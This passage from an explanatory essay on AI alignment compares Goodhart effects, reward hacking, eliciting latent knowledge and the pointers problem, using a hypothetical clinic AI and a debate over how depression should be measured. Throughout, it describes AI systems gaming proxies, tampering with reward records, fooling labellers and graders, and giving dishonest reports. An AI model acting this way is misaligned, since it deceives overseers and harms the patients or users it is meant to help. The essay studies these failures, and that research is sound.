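Wentworth adds that this explanation assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is a "real" value for it to differ from. That assumption is safe for genocide, since the victims are dead whether or not anyone photographs their graves, and an AI with a very different world model could still count them. The example therefore illustrates a Goodhart effect well but the narrow pointers problem poorly. If the person had been ranking worlds by how happy the ghosts in them were, it would be much less clear what could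 make a ranking wrong.

One possible fix is for the AI to list the actions it could take and ask people to rank them, so that it gains nothing by choosing flattering pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work for people who had unlimited time to think and an accurate world model that could represent everything the AI might do. Real people would make mistakes about the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their world model.

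It is also hard to define an "accurate" world model. Scientists usually test a model by how well it predicts observations, but the person ranking the actions has to be right about latent variables, such as whether strangers are happy. Wentworth asks what being right would mean if those variables correspond to nothing in the world. Without an answer, we can't say whether a proxy differs from its target, or by how much.

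Recent theory about proxies makes a similar assumption. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model in which the state of the world is a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty in it. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy leaves some out. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources mean that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

with neither x nor y below zero. Someone who can measure only happiness maximises x. If they start with 3 of each, true utility begins at 6. The most happiness they can reach is about 4.25, which leaves no beauty at all, so true utility falls to 4.25. If they had started with only 2 of each, true utility would have risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Ignoring beauty therefore doesn't always make things worse than they were.

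Neth also asks how much we have to assume about true utility for such results to hold. One of his conditions doesn't depend on the utility function's scale or zero point, and others assume even less. This partly answers Steiner's challenge that people have no single V, because a family of related functions will do. But every function in the family takes the same list of features, so the model can't help someone who doesn't yet know whether "happiness" belongs on the list.

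### Predicting the label

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives another reason why an AI might learn about people's judgements instead of what they are judging. The AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places objects in front of its camera, and another presses a button whenever they see a strawberry there.

Each button press comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, decides that it is a strawberry and presses the button. People want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but its training data contain only the button presses.

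Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries explains this label, so to predict it, an AI must know that banana peels on the floor make the button more likely to go down. Similarly, if a convincing plastic strawberry gets into the training data, the AI must know what fools the labeller to predict its label. If 30 out of 10,000 labels are wrong for reasons like these, a perfect concept of a strawberry predicts 9,970 of them, while a perfect model of what makes someone press the button predicts all 10,000.

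A model of the button can predict whatever the concept of a strawberry could, even though the button comes later in the causal chain, because real strawberries also cause people to press it. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best predictor of the labels is always "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed". An AI with that goal could make a plastic strawberry, or build a small robot to run over and press the button.

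Experiments wouldn't correct the AI. If it made a plastic strawberry to test whether "strawberry" includes plastic ones, the labeller would be fooled and press the button. A second labeller with the power to overrule the first could be fooled too. The problem might also appear late, because it arises only once the AI understands people well enough to model the labeller.

Yudkowsky suggests several remedies. The AI could stay close to its examples, such as by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Before acting, it could ask people in words which concept they meant. Designers could also forbid it to use anything that happens after the strawberry reaches the pedestal, but it might then learn a very complicated property of the object that amounts to "looks like a strawberry to the labeller". Limiting how complicated the concept can become might prevent this. Yudkowsky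 thought the task didn't look impossible for machine learning.

Everyone in this story knows that a plastic strawberry isn't a strawberry, so the narrow pointers problem doesn't arise. The difficulty is that the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, a problem that Friedl and colleagues later stated as a theorem.

ARC thinks label errors matter less than how a system learns. In an appendix to their report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's essay and point out that training could produce a human simulator even if every label were right. Which reporter it produced would then depend on the training method's inductive bias. If this bias favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small enough number of errors. ARC wants to understand the bias first because it determines how many errors training can tolerate.

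Christiano and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about reducing the errors. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck the few labels that most influenced the system. If training needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. If it needs a billion labels with no mistakes, the rate has to be around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be possible with enough care.

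Errors give the human simulator an advantage, and removing them only produces a tie, so ARC's reply doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that Yudkowsky may have used "best possible" predictor to mean the simplest or most natural one, which would make his argument partly about inductive bias too.

Demski describes a more general failure, in which a system mistakes the process that gives it feedback for what the feedback is supposed to teach. Wireheading is one example, and the AI that learns to hide massacres looks like another. Training on outputs alone can't discourage this, just as marks alone can't rule out a human simulator. Demski suggests also giving feedback on how the system reasons. The system would then treat all feedback, of whatever kind, as only a proxy for what people value.

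This advice assumes that the feedback is about something other than itself. Suppose a believer in ghosts presses a button whenever they think an AI has pleased the ghosts. Looking past the button presses to what they are about doesn't help, because the ghosts don't exist, and the AI may have nothing to learn except a model of the believer. Steiner is a little more optimistic, because people who light incense for ghosts may also do it out of custom or because they like incense, so their behaviour could still reveal something they value.

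### Definitions that survive optimisation

A good enough definition of what people value might let them avoid both Goodhart effects and the pointers problem. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) calls such a definition a True Name, meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working however hard someone optimises for it.

Most measures stop working once they become targets. In an old story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight instead, it made nails that were more like lumps of steel.

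Wentworth's example of a definition that does hold up comes from security. Engineers worry that a device's radio emissions will reveal its internal signals, so they design it to have zero correlation between the two, but the emissions can still reveal information about the signals. Suppose an internal signal S is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device emits L = S². The correlation is zero because L is 1 both when S is 1 and when S is −1. But an eavesdropper who receives L = 0 knows that S is 0.

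The engineers should have asked for zero mutual information, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. In this case it is

I(S; L) = H(L) − H(L | S) ≈ 0.92 − 0 = 0.92

where H is entropy. If it were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything about S from L, however clever they were.

A True Name for human values, which Wentworth qualifies with "insofar as such a thing exists", would specify the target and be safe to maximise. Alternatively, a machine could generate the True Name from a pointer to human values. Competition and reputation reward companies that make good nails, even though nobody has written down a formula for a good nail. Designers might similarly be able to specify a process that finds out what people value without first listing those values.

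One reader objected that mutual information is never exactly zero in a physical device, and that nobody could confirm a value of zero from a finite number of measurements. For example, if two unrelated fair coins both land heads, heads, tails, an estimate from those flips suggests that each coin reveals 0.92 bits about the other.

Wentworth answered in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart problems are about "generalization, not approximation". Suppose the proxy U is never further than ε from the target V. Let a be the outcome with the highest U, and b the outcome with the highest V. Then

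V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

An AI that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. If the publisher's reader never misjudged a manuscript by more than 0.1, the chosen manuscript would be at most 0.2 worse than the best, even if there were a million to choose from. Serious Goodhart effects need a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, usually in unfamiliar conditions. This weakens Demski's warning about approximate values, although a small error is hard to guarantee in every situation an AI could bring about.

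In the same comments, Wentworth uses an imaginary dialogue to explain why a search for True Names leads back to the pointers problem. A philosopher starts to ask about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "want" means. The philosopher suggests a utility function. When the researcher asks what its inputs are, the philosopher answers that they are variables in Alice's and Bob's world models. The researcher then has to ask what makes one of those variables correspond to an actual apple. A True Name for human values would solve the narrow pointers problem, but only because finding it requires solving that problem.

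Another reader pointed out that engineers with the right definition can still overlook a leak, such as vibrations from a running device. A True Name for human values would have a similar limit, because designers would still face Ngo's motivation problem of building a system that follows it.

### Does an AI need such exact values?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks much of the demand for exact definitions comes from a bad way of designing AI systems, in which one part of the system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the system's only goal is a high grade. Such a system will search for plans that fool the grader, so the grader has to be right about every plan it could be given. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls this kind of grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

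Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about plans that she would judge to be hard-working, or about working hard itself. At first, the two children behave alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives higher marks to plans that involve spending time near him. The first child starts to spend less time on schoolwork and more in the gym. If that child became superintelligent, it might discover a strange series of scribbles that would make the mother give a mark of ten million instead of eight or nine. The second child has no reason to look for those scribbles, because they wouldn't help anyone work hard.

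Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on a person's decisions, which needn't be perfect. Someone who likes sweets might reach for them when they see them, plan trips to the shop, and salivate at the word. They would still like sweets if they stopped salivating. Turner also compares a person fanatical about pink diamonds with one fanatical about white diamonds. Their values differ slightly, but either would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that cared about diamonds would also avoid lines of thought that might trick it, because it could predict that being tricked would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner accepts that it could still make mistakes or be deceived by someone else.

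One critic replied that both designs fail if they are imperfect enough. An AI that seeks high grades will manipulate the grader, and an AI with the wrong values will compete with people for resources. Turner's argument is still a good reason to doubt that every small error in an AI's values must lead to disaster. It is less clear how to train an AI that resembles the second child. Turner proposes rewarding an AI when it collects diamonds, but Demski's point about feedback applies here too, because an AI that cared about whatever its trainers took to be diamonds would earn the same rewards.

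A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* asked Wentworth whether the human brain's reward system rewards exactly the right things, since people acquire values without any obvious guarantee that it does. Wentworth agreed that an AI's goal need not match its training objective. But designers would still have to know which values they wanted the AI to have, and those values would have to match what people want in every way that matters. Turner gives good reasons to relax the second requirement, but not the first. For example, a mother who can't decide whether "working hard" means putting in long hours or learning a lot doesn't know which value she wants her child to learn.

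## How can one tell which problem a failure shows?

To find out what went wrong at the clinic, someone has to compare how the patients really are with what the records show and what the system predicted. A typical patient has trouble with sleep, appetite, energy, concentration and mood, as in Demski's example of depression. Suppose each symptom is scored from 0 (no trouble) to 4 (severe trouble), and all five start at 3, for a total of 15.

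### One patient, several outcomes

If a year of coaching through the system's exercises lowers the patient's questionnaire total to 5, but a careful interviewer would still find 15, the failure is a Goodhart effect. If the system instead edits the records so that the database shows 0, while the patient's answers still add up to 15, it is reward tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to prevent a different failure, in which the predictor forecasts a total of 15 for next year but a dishonest reporter tells the doctors that a treatment they favour will make the patient "better".

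In each of these cases, the patient's real score is still 15 and somebody believes otherwise, so the real scores are enough to expose the failure. They aren't enough to settle which of two treatments leaves less depression, even if the doctors already know everything about both. For example, plan A will leave the patient's mood at 4 and the other four symptoms at 0, for a total of 4, while plan B will leave all five symptoms at 1, for a total of 5. The doctors would still have to decide which outcome counts as less depression, even though nobody has coached the patients or edited anything and the reporter is honest.

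If "depression" means the sum of the symptoms, the answer is Plan A, by 4 to 5. If it means low mood above all, the answer is Plan B, by 1 to 4. There are also positions in between. Count mood w times and every other symptom once. Plan A then scores 4w and Plan B scores w + 4, so Plan A is worse whenever

4w > w + 4, which means w > 4/3

Mood only has to count a third more than each of the other symptoms to reverse the result.

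"Depression" might also mean a hidden condition that causes all five symptoms. Plan A might consist of separate drugs for sleep, appetite, energy and concentration, which leave that condition unchanged. Or it might cure the condition in a patient whose mood is still low because of a bereavement. Doctors who knew every fact could tell which of these had happened. But they might instead know that no such condition exists, in which case this meaning of the word doesn't rank the plans.

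The clinic's old records can't settle the matter, because the symptoms used to rise and fall together. If every past patient had five equal scores, mood was always a fifth of the total, so ranking patients by mood gave the same order as ranking them by the total. The doctors could have worked together for decades without noticing that they meant different things by "depression", and a single doctor could have worked that long without ever deciding what they meant by it.

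### What psychologists disagree about

Psychologists disagree about what connects the symptoms of a mental disorder. In much of medicine, symptoms share a cause. A lung tumour can make someone cough up blood, have chest pain and run short of breath, and all of these improve if doctors destroy the tumour. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, points out that researchers have found no such cause for nearly all mental disorders, and proposes that this is because none exists. In his theory, symptoms cause one another, and if the links are strong enough, they can keep each other going long after the original trigger has passed. Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in a commentary with the same title, describe symptoms on this view as parts of a disorder rather than its effects, much as players are parts of a team.

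*Don't blame the model*, a 2018 reply to the network approach, argues that nothing is inherently wrong with the older common-cause models.

Questionnaires alone can't easily decide between these views. According to *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, every network of linked symptoms has an equivalent model with hidden causes that fits the data equally well. But the equivalent model is often implausible. For example, a network of five symptoms could require four hidden causes whose strengths follow a complicated rule that nobody has reason to believe. Researchers can therefore test specific versions of these views against each other. If bad sleep lowered mood only by draining people's energy, sleep and mood would be unrelated among people with equal energy. A single hidden cause couldn't produce that pattern unless one of the symptoms measured the cause perfectly.

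A more direct test would be to give people a treatment that acts only on sleep. If the symptoms affect one another, better sleep should improve some of the others, but if they only share a cause, it shouldn't.

Experiments like this could show what causes what, but the doctors would still have to decide what to count. On Borsboom's account, two people with the same symptoms may differ in whether they have a disorder at all. One is grieving and will recover in time, while the other's symptoms have become self-sustaining. van Bork, Lunansky and Borsboom (2024), in *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology*, list five things a measure of depression could aim at if the network view is right:

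- the pattern of links between a person's symptoms
- how many symptoms the person has now
- how many they would be expected to have, given those links
- how easily a setback would tip them into lasting depression
- whether they are already stuck there

Even someone who fully knew two people's networks might be unable to say who was more depressed, because networks can differ without there being an obvious way to rank them.

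Counting current symptoms requires a cutoff. If a symptom counts as present at a score of 1 or higher, Plan A leaves one symptom and Plan B leaves five. With a cutoff of 2, Plan A still leaves one, but Plan B leaves none.

The choice between the sum and mood has already affected how people judge antidepressants. Most company-sponsored trials of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, have measured depression by adding up 17 items on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. About half of the company-sponsored trials found no significant advantage over a placebo. Hieronymus, Emilsson and colleagues, in *Consistent superiority of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors over placebo*, looked at the item for depressed mood instead. The drug then had a significant advantage in 29 of 32 comparisons, according to a summary of the study, cme30.eu's *Are antidepressants more effective than usually assumed?*

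Part of this is ordinary measurement error. *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates* reports that the drugs' side effects are associated with the 17-item sum, mainly through items that resemble those side effects, and much less or not at all with the mood item. A drug that upset people's sleep could therefore look like one that failed to treat depression. Removing this error would give researchers a better proxy, but they would still have to decide whether a drug that improves someone's mood but not their other symptoms has treated their depression or only part of it.

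Clinicians seem to hold some of both views. *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (Schumacher and Kriston, 2026) reports a survey of 257 clinicians, mostly in Germany, who rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Their average rating was 1.4 for statements describing mental disorders as networks of interacting symptoms, and 1.5 for the statement that treatment should target the underlying cause. But they were neutral (−0.1) on whether most symptoms have the same underlying cause. The paper describes the evidence for the network theory as "rather mixed", so some of the disagreement may end when researchers know more.

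### Would fully informed people agree?

The definitions of the four problems suggest some questions to ask about any failure. These questions are not an established procedure, and the answer to any of them can be misleading.

The first question is whether people who knew all the facts would agree on which outcome was better. They would in the cases of the coached answers, the edited record and the false report, because nearly everyone would rather have a patient at 5 than at 15. They would also agree about the coding tests that language models gamed, because the written description settled what the program should do. If informed people can't agree whether Plan A or Plan B leaves less depression, better measurement and more honest reports won't help them, and the pointers problem is a likely explanation.

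People can agree about one comparison and still have no settled standard. Most doctors might prefer Plan B to Plan A only because Plan A's mood score of 4 is as bad as the scale allows. That would show that they give mood a weight above 4/3, but not how far above. They could still disagree about a Plan C that leaves mood at 3 and everything else at 0. A doctor who counts mood 1.5 times prefers Plan C, which totals 4.5 against Plan B's 5.5. One who counts it three times prefers Plan B, which totals 7 against Plan C's 9.

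People may also agree on a plan without settling what "depression" means. Demski allows that an AI might drop the word altogether and follow whatever policy people expect to turn out well. If the doctors, the patient and the patient's family all want Plan B, the clinic can go ahead without deciding what depression is.

Disagreement can also mislead, because it may come from a conflict of interests. A patient who wants to feel happier and an employer who wants the patient back at work may rank the plans differently, even though each knows exactly what they want. Asking both which plan leaves less depression, rather than which they prefer, would help to distinguish such a conflict from a pointers problem.

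The hardest requirement to meet is that people be "fully informed". People who don't know about the hidden genocide in *The Pointers Problem* would agree only because of what they had been shown. Nobody can know everything about a real treatment either, and whoever chooses which facts to present can influence what people decide.

### Does the model's prediction contain the missing fact?

The predictor has already put next year's total at 15 when the reporter says "better". The doctors lack a fact that the system has, so this is a case for ELK. The coached patient's case may be different. If the system learned only to predict questionnaire answers, it predicts 5 and may contain no information about the real 15. Even a perfectly honest reporter could then offer nothing better, and the clinic would need another way to find out how its patients are.

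With Plans A and B, no fact about the patient is missing. Researchers can't reliably identify a variable inside the model that means "depression" by finding one that rose and fell with depression in the old records. The sum, mood and other things rose and fell with depression too, so the variable could be tracking any of them. *Common cause versus dynamic mutualism*, a paper on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), makes a similar point about statistics. A factor that researchers calculate from several symptoms only summarises what the symptoms share, though people often take it for a cause.

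Researchers can also get this test wrong. They may miss a fact because the model stores it in a form they don't recognise, or they may train a probe that works out the real total from raw details, such as cancelled appointments, that the model itself never combined. One check is to alter the supposed fact inside the model. If it represents how ill the patient is, the model's predictions of days off work should change too.

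Finding the fact doesn't rule out the other problems. A system that edits the database may correctly predict that the patient hasn't improved. An honest reporter would reveal this, but the system would still earn reward for the edit unless the clinic acted on the report.

### Does the failure fade under weaker optimisation?

The clinic could run the same year again and let the system try fewer exercises. The results for the coached patient might look like this:

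| Exercises tried | Total from the patient's answers | Total from an interview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

A light search finds exercises that help a little, but as the search gets heavier, it finds exercises that change the answers without helping. This growing gap between the answers and the actual benefit suggests a Goodhart effect.

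However, other failures can fade too. A weaker system may never discover that it can edit the database. But if editing is easy to discover, even a weak system will do it, and the failure won't fade.

The pointers problem can also seem to disappear under weaker optimisation. With a light search, the system would mostly suggest ordinary treatments, which improve all five symptoms together, so the sum and mood would rank them the same way. It would suggest something as lopsided as Plan A only after searching widely. A clinic that saw its troubles disappear might therefore conclude that it had a clear target and a bad proxy, when it had only stopped producing the cases that its doctors disagree about. It could find out which problem it had by showing informed people the strange outcomes and asking them which is better.

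### Did the system act on the reward process?

Reward tampering can be the easiest problem to identify, because many databases keep a log of who changed what. If the log records that the system changed a total from 15 to 0, the system tampered with its reward.

A change in the log may still be a legitimate correction. For example, a nurse might have typed 51 instead of 15 when the highest possible total is 20. A log with no changes doesn't show that the system behaved well either, because nudging unhappy patients to leave wouldn't appear in it.

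The coached answers are harder to classify. Patients fill in the questionnaire, so they are arguably part of the process that produces the reward, and the system has changed how they answer. But good therapy also changes how patients answer, by making them feel better. Whether the coaching counts as tampering depends on how the clinic separates the patients it wants to help from the instrument that measures them. Either way, the system has gained reward without helping the patients, so this is reward hacking in the broad sense.

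### What each problem takes for granted

The questions give different answers because the problems start from different assumptions.

| Problem | What it takes as given | What fails | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart effect | A target, and a proxy that tracked it before optimisation | The proxy and the target come apart as optimisation increases | A proxy that stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions, or less optimisation |
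| Reward hacking | An intended task, and a reward meant to track it | The system earns the reward without doing the task | Rewards and training that don't favour the shortcut and, against tampering, a protected reward process |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A question with a clear answer, and a model that has the answer | The reporter gives the answer that people would believe | A way of training that reliably produces a direct translator |
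| Pointers problem | A person who values something in their own world model | Nobody can say what, if anything, it corresponds to elsewhere | An exact account of what corresponds to what or, if nothing does, a decision about what to value instead |

For the clinic, the last fix could mean deciding how much mood should count. Demski would rather have the doctors judge whether the system's estimates match what they mean by depression, so they might not need to write a formula.

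### When several problems occur together

One problem can hide another. Suppose the system has followed Plan A, which leaves the patient's mood at 4 and the other symptoms at 0, and has also taught the patient to rate their mood as 2. The record therefore shows a total of 2. When a doctor asks how the patient is doing, the reporter outputs "much less depressed", but the predictor forecasts that the patient's mood will stay at 4.

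The false mood score hides most of the disagreement about what depression means. On the recorded scores, Plan A gets 2w and Plan B gets w + 4, so a doctor would think Plan A worse only if they counted mood more than four times as much as each other symptom. On the real scores, the threshold is only 4/3 times. Doctors who saw only the records might nearly all prefer Plan A and wrongly believe that they agreed about what "depression" means.

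An interview would correct the mood score from 2 to 4. An honest reporter would make the same correction without an interview, because the predictor already has the right figure. The doctors would then find that they disagree, and neither the interview nor the reporter could resolve that disagreement.

The labels matter less when one remedy covers several problems, and someone who runs a clinic may then reasonably see them as a distraction from finding out what is wrong and fixing it. For example, if the system could recommend only treatments close to the usual ones, it would have less chance to find exercises that coach patients, and it would seldom produce a patient like Plan A's. The doctors might never need to decide what depression is, but they would also miss any unusual treatment that worked much better.

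Other remedies work for one problem and leave another untouched. Suppose the clinic can afford one improvement, and it replaces the questionnaire with skilled interviewers. This works for the coached patient. The interviewers find 15 where the questionnaire found 5, so the system no longer gets a better score by teaching people to sound cheerful. But it doesn't help with the choice between Plan A and Plan B. The interviewers will accurately measure totals of 4 and 5, and a system whose job is to lower the total will choose Plan A, which leaves patients' mood as low as the scale goes. For that problem, the clinic would have done better to ask patients how much their mood mattered to them.
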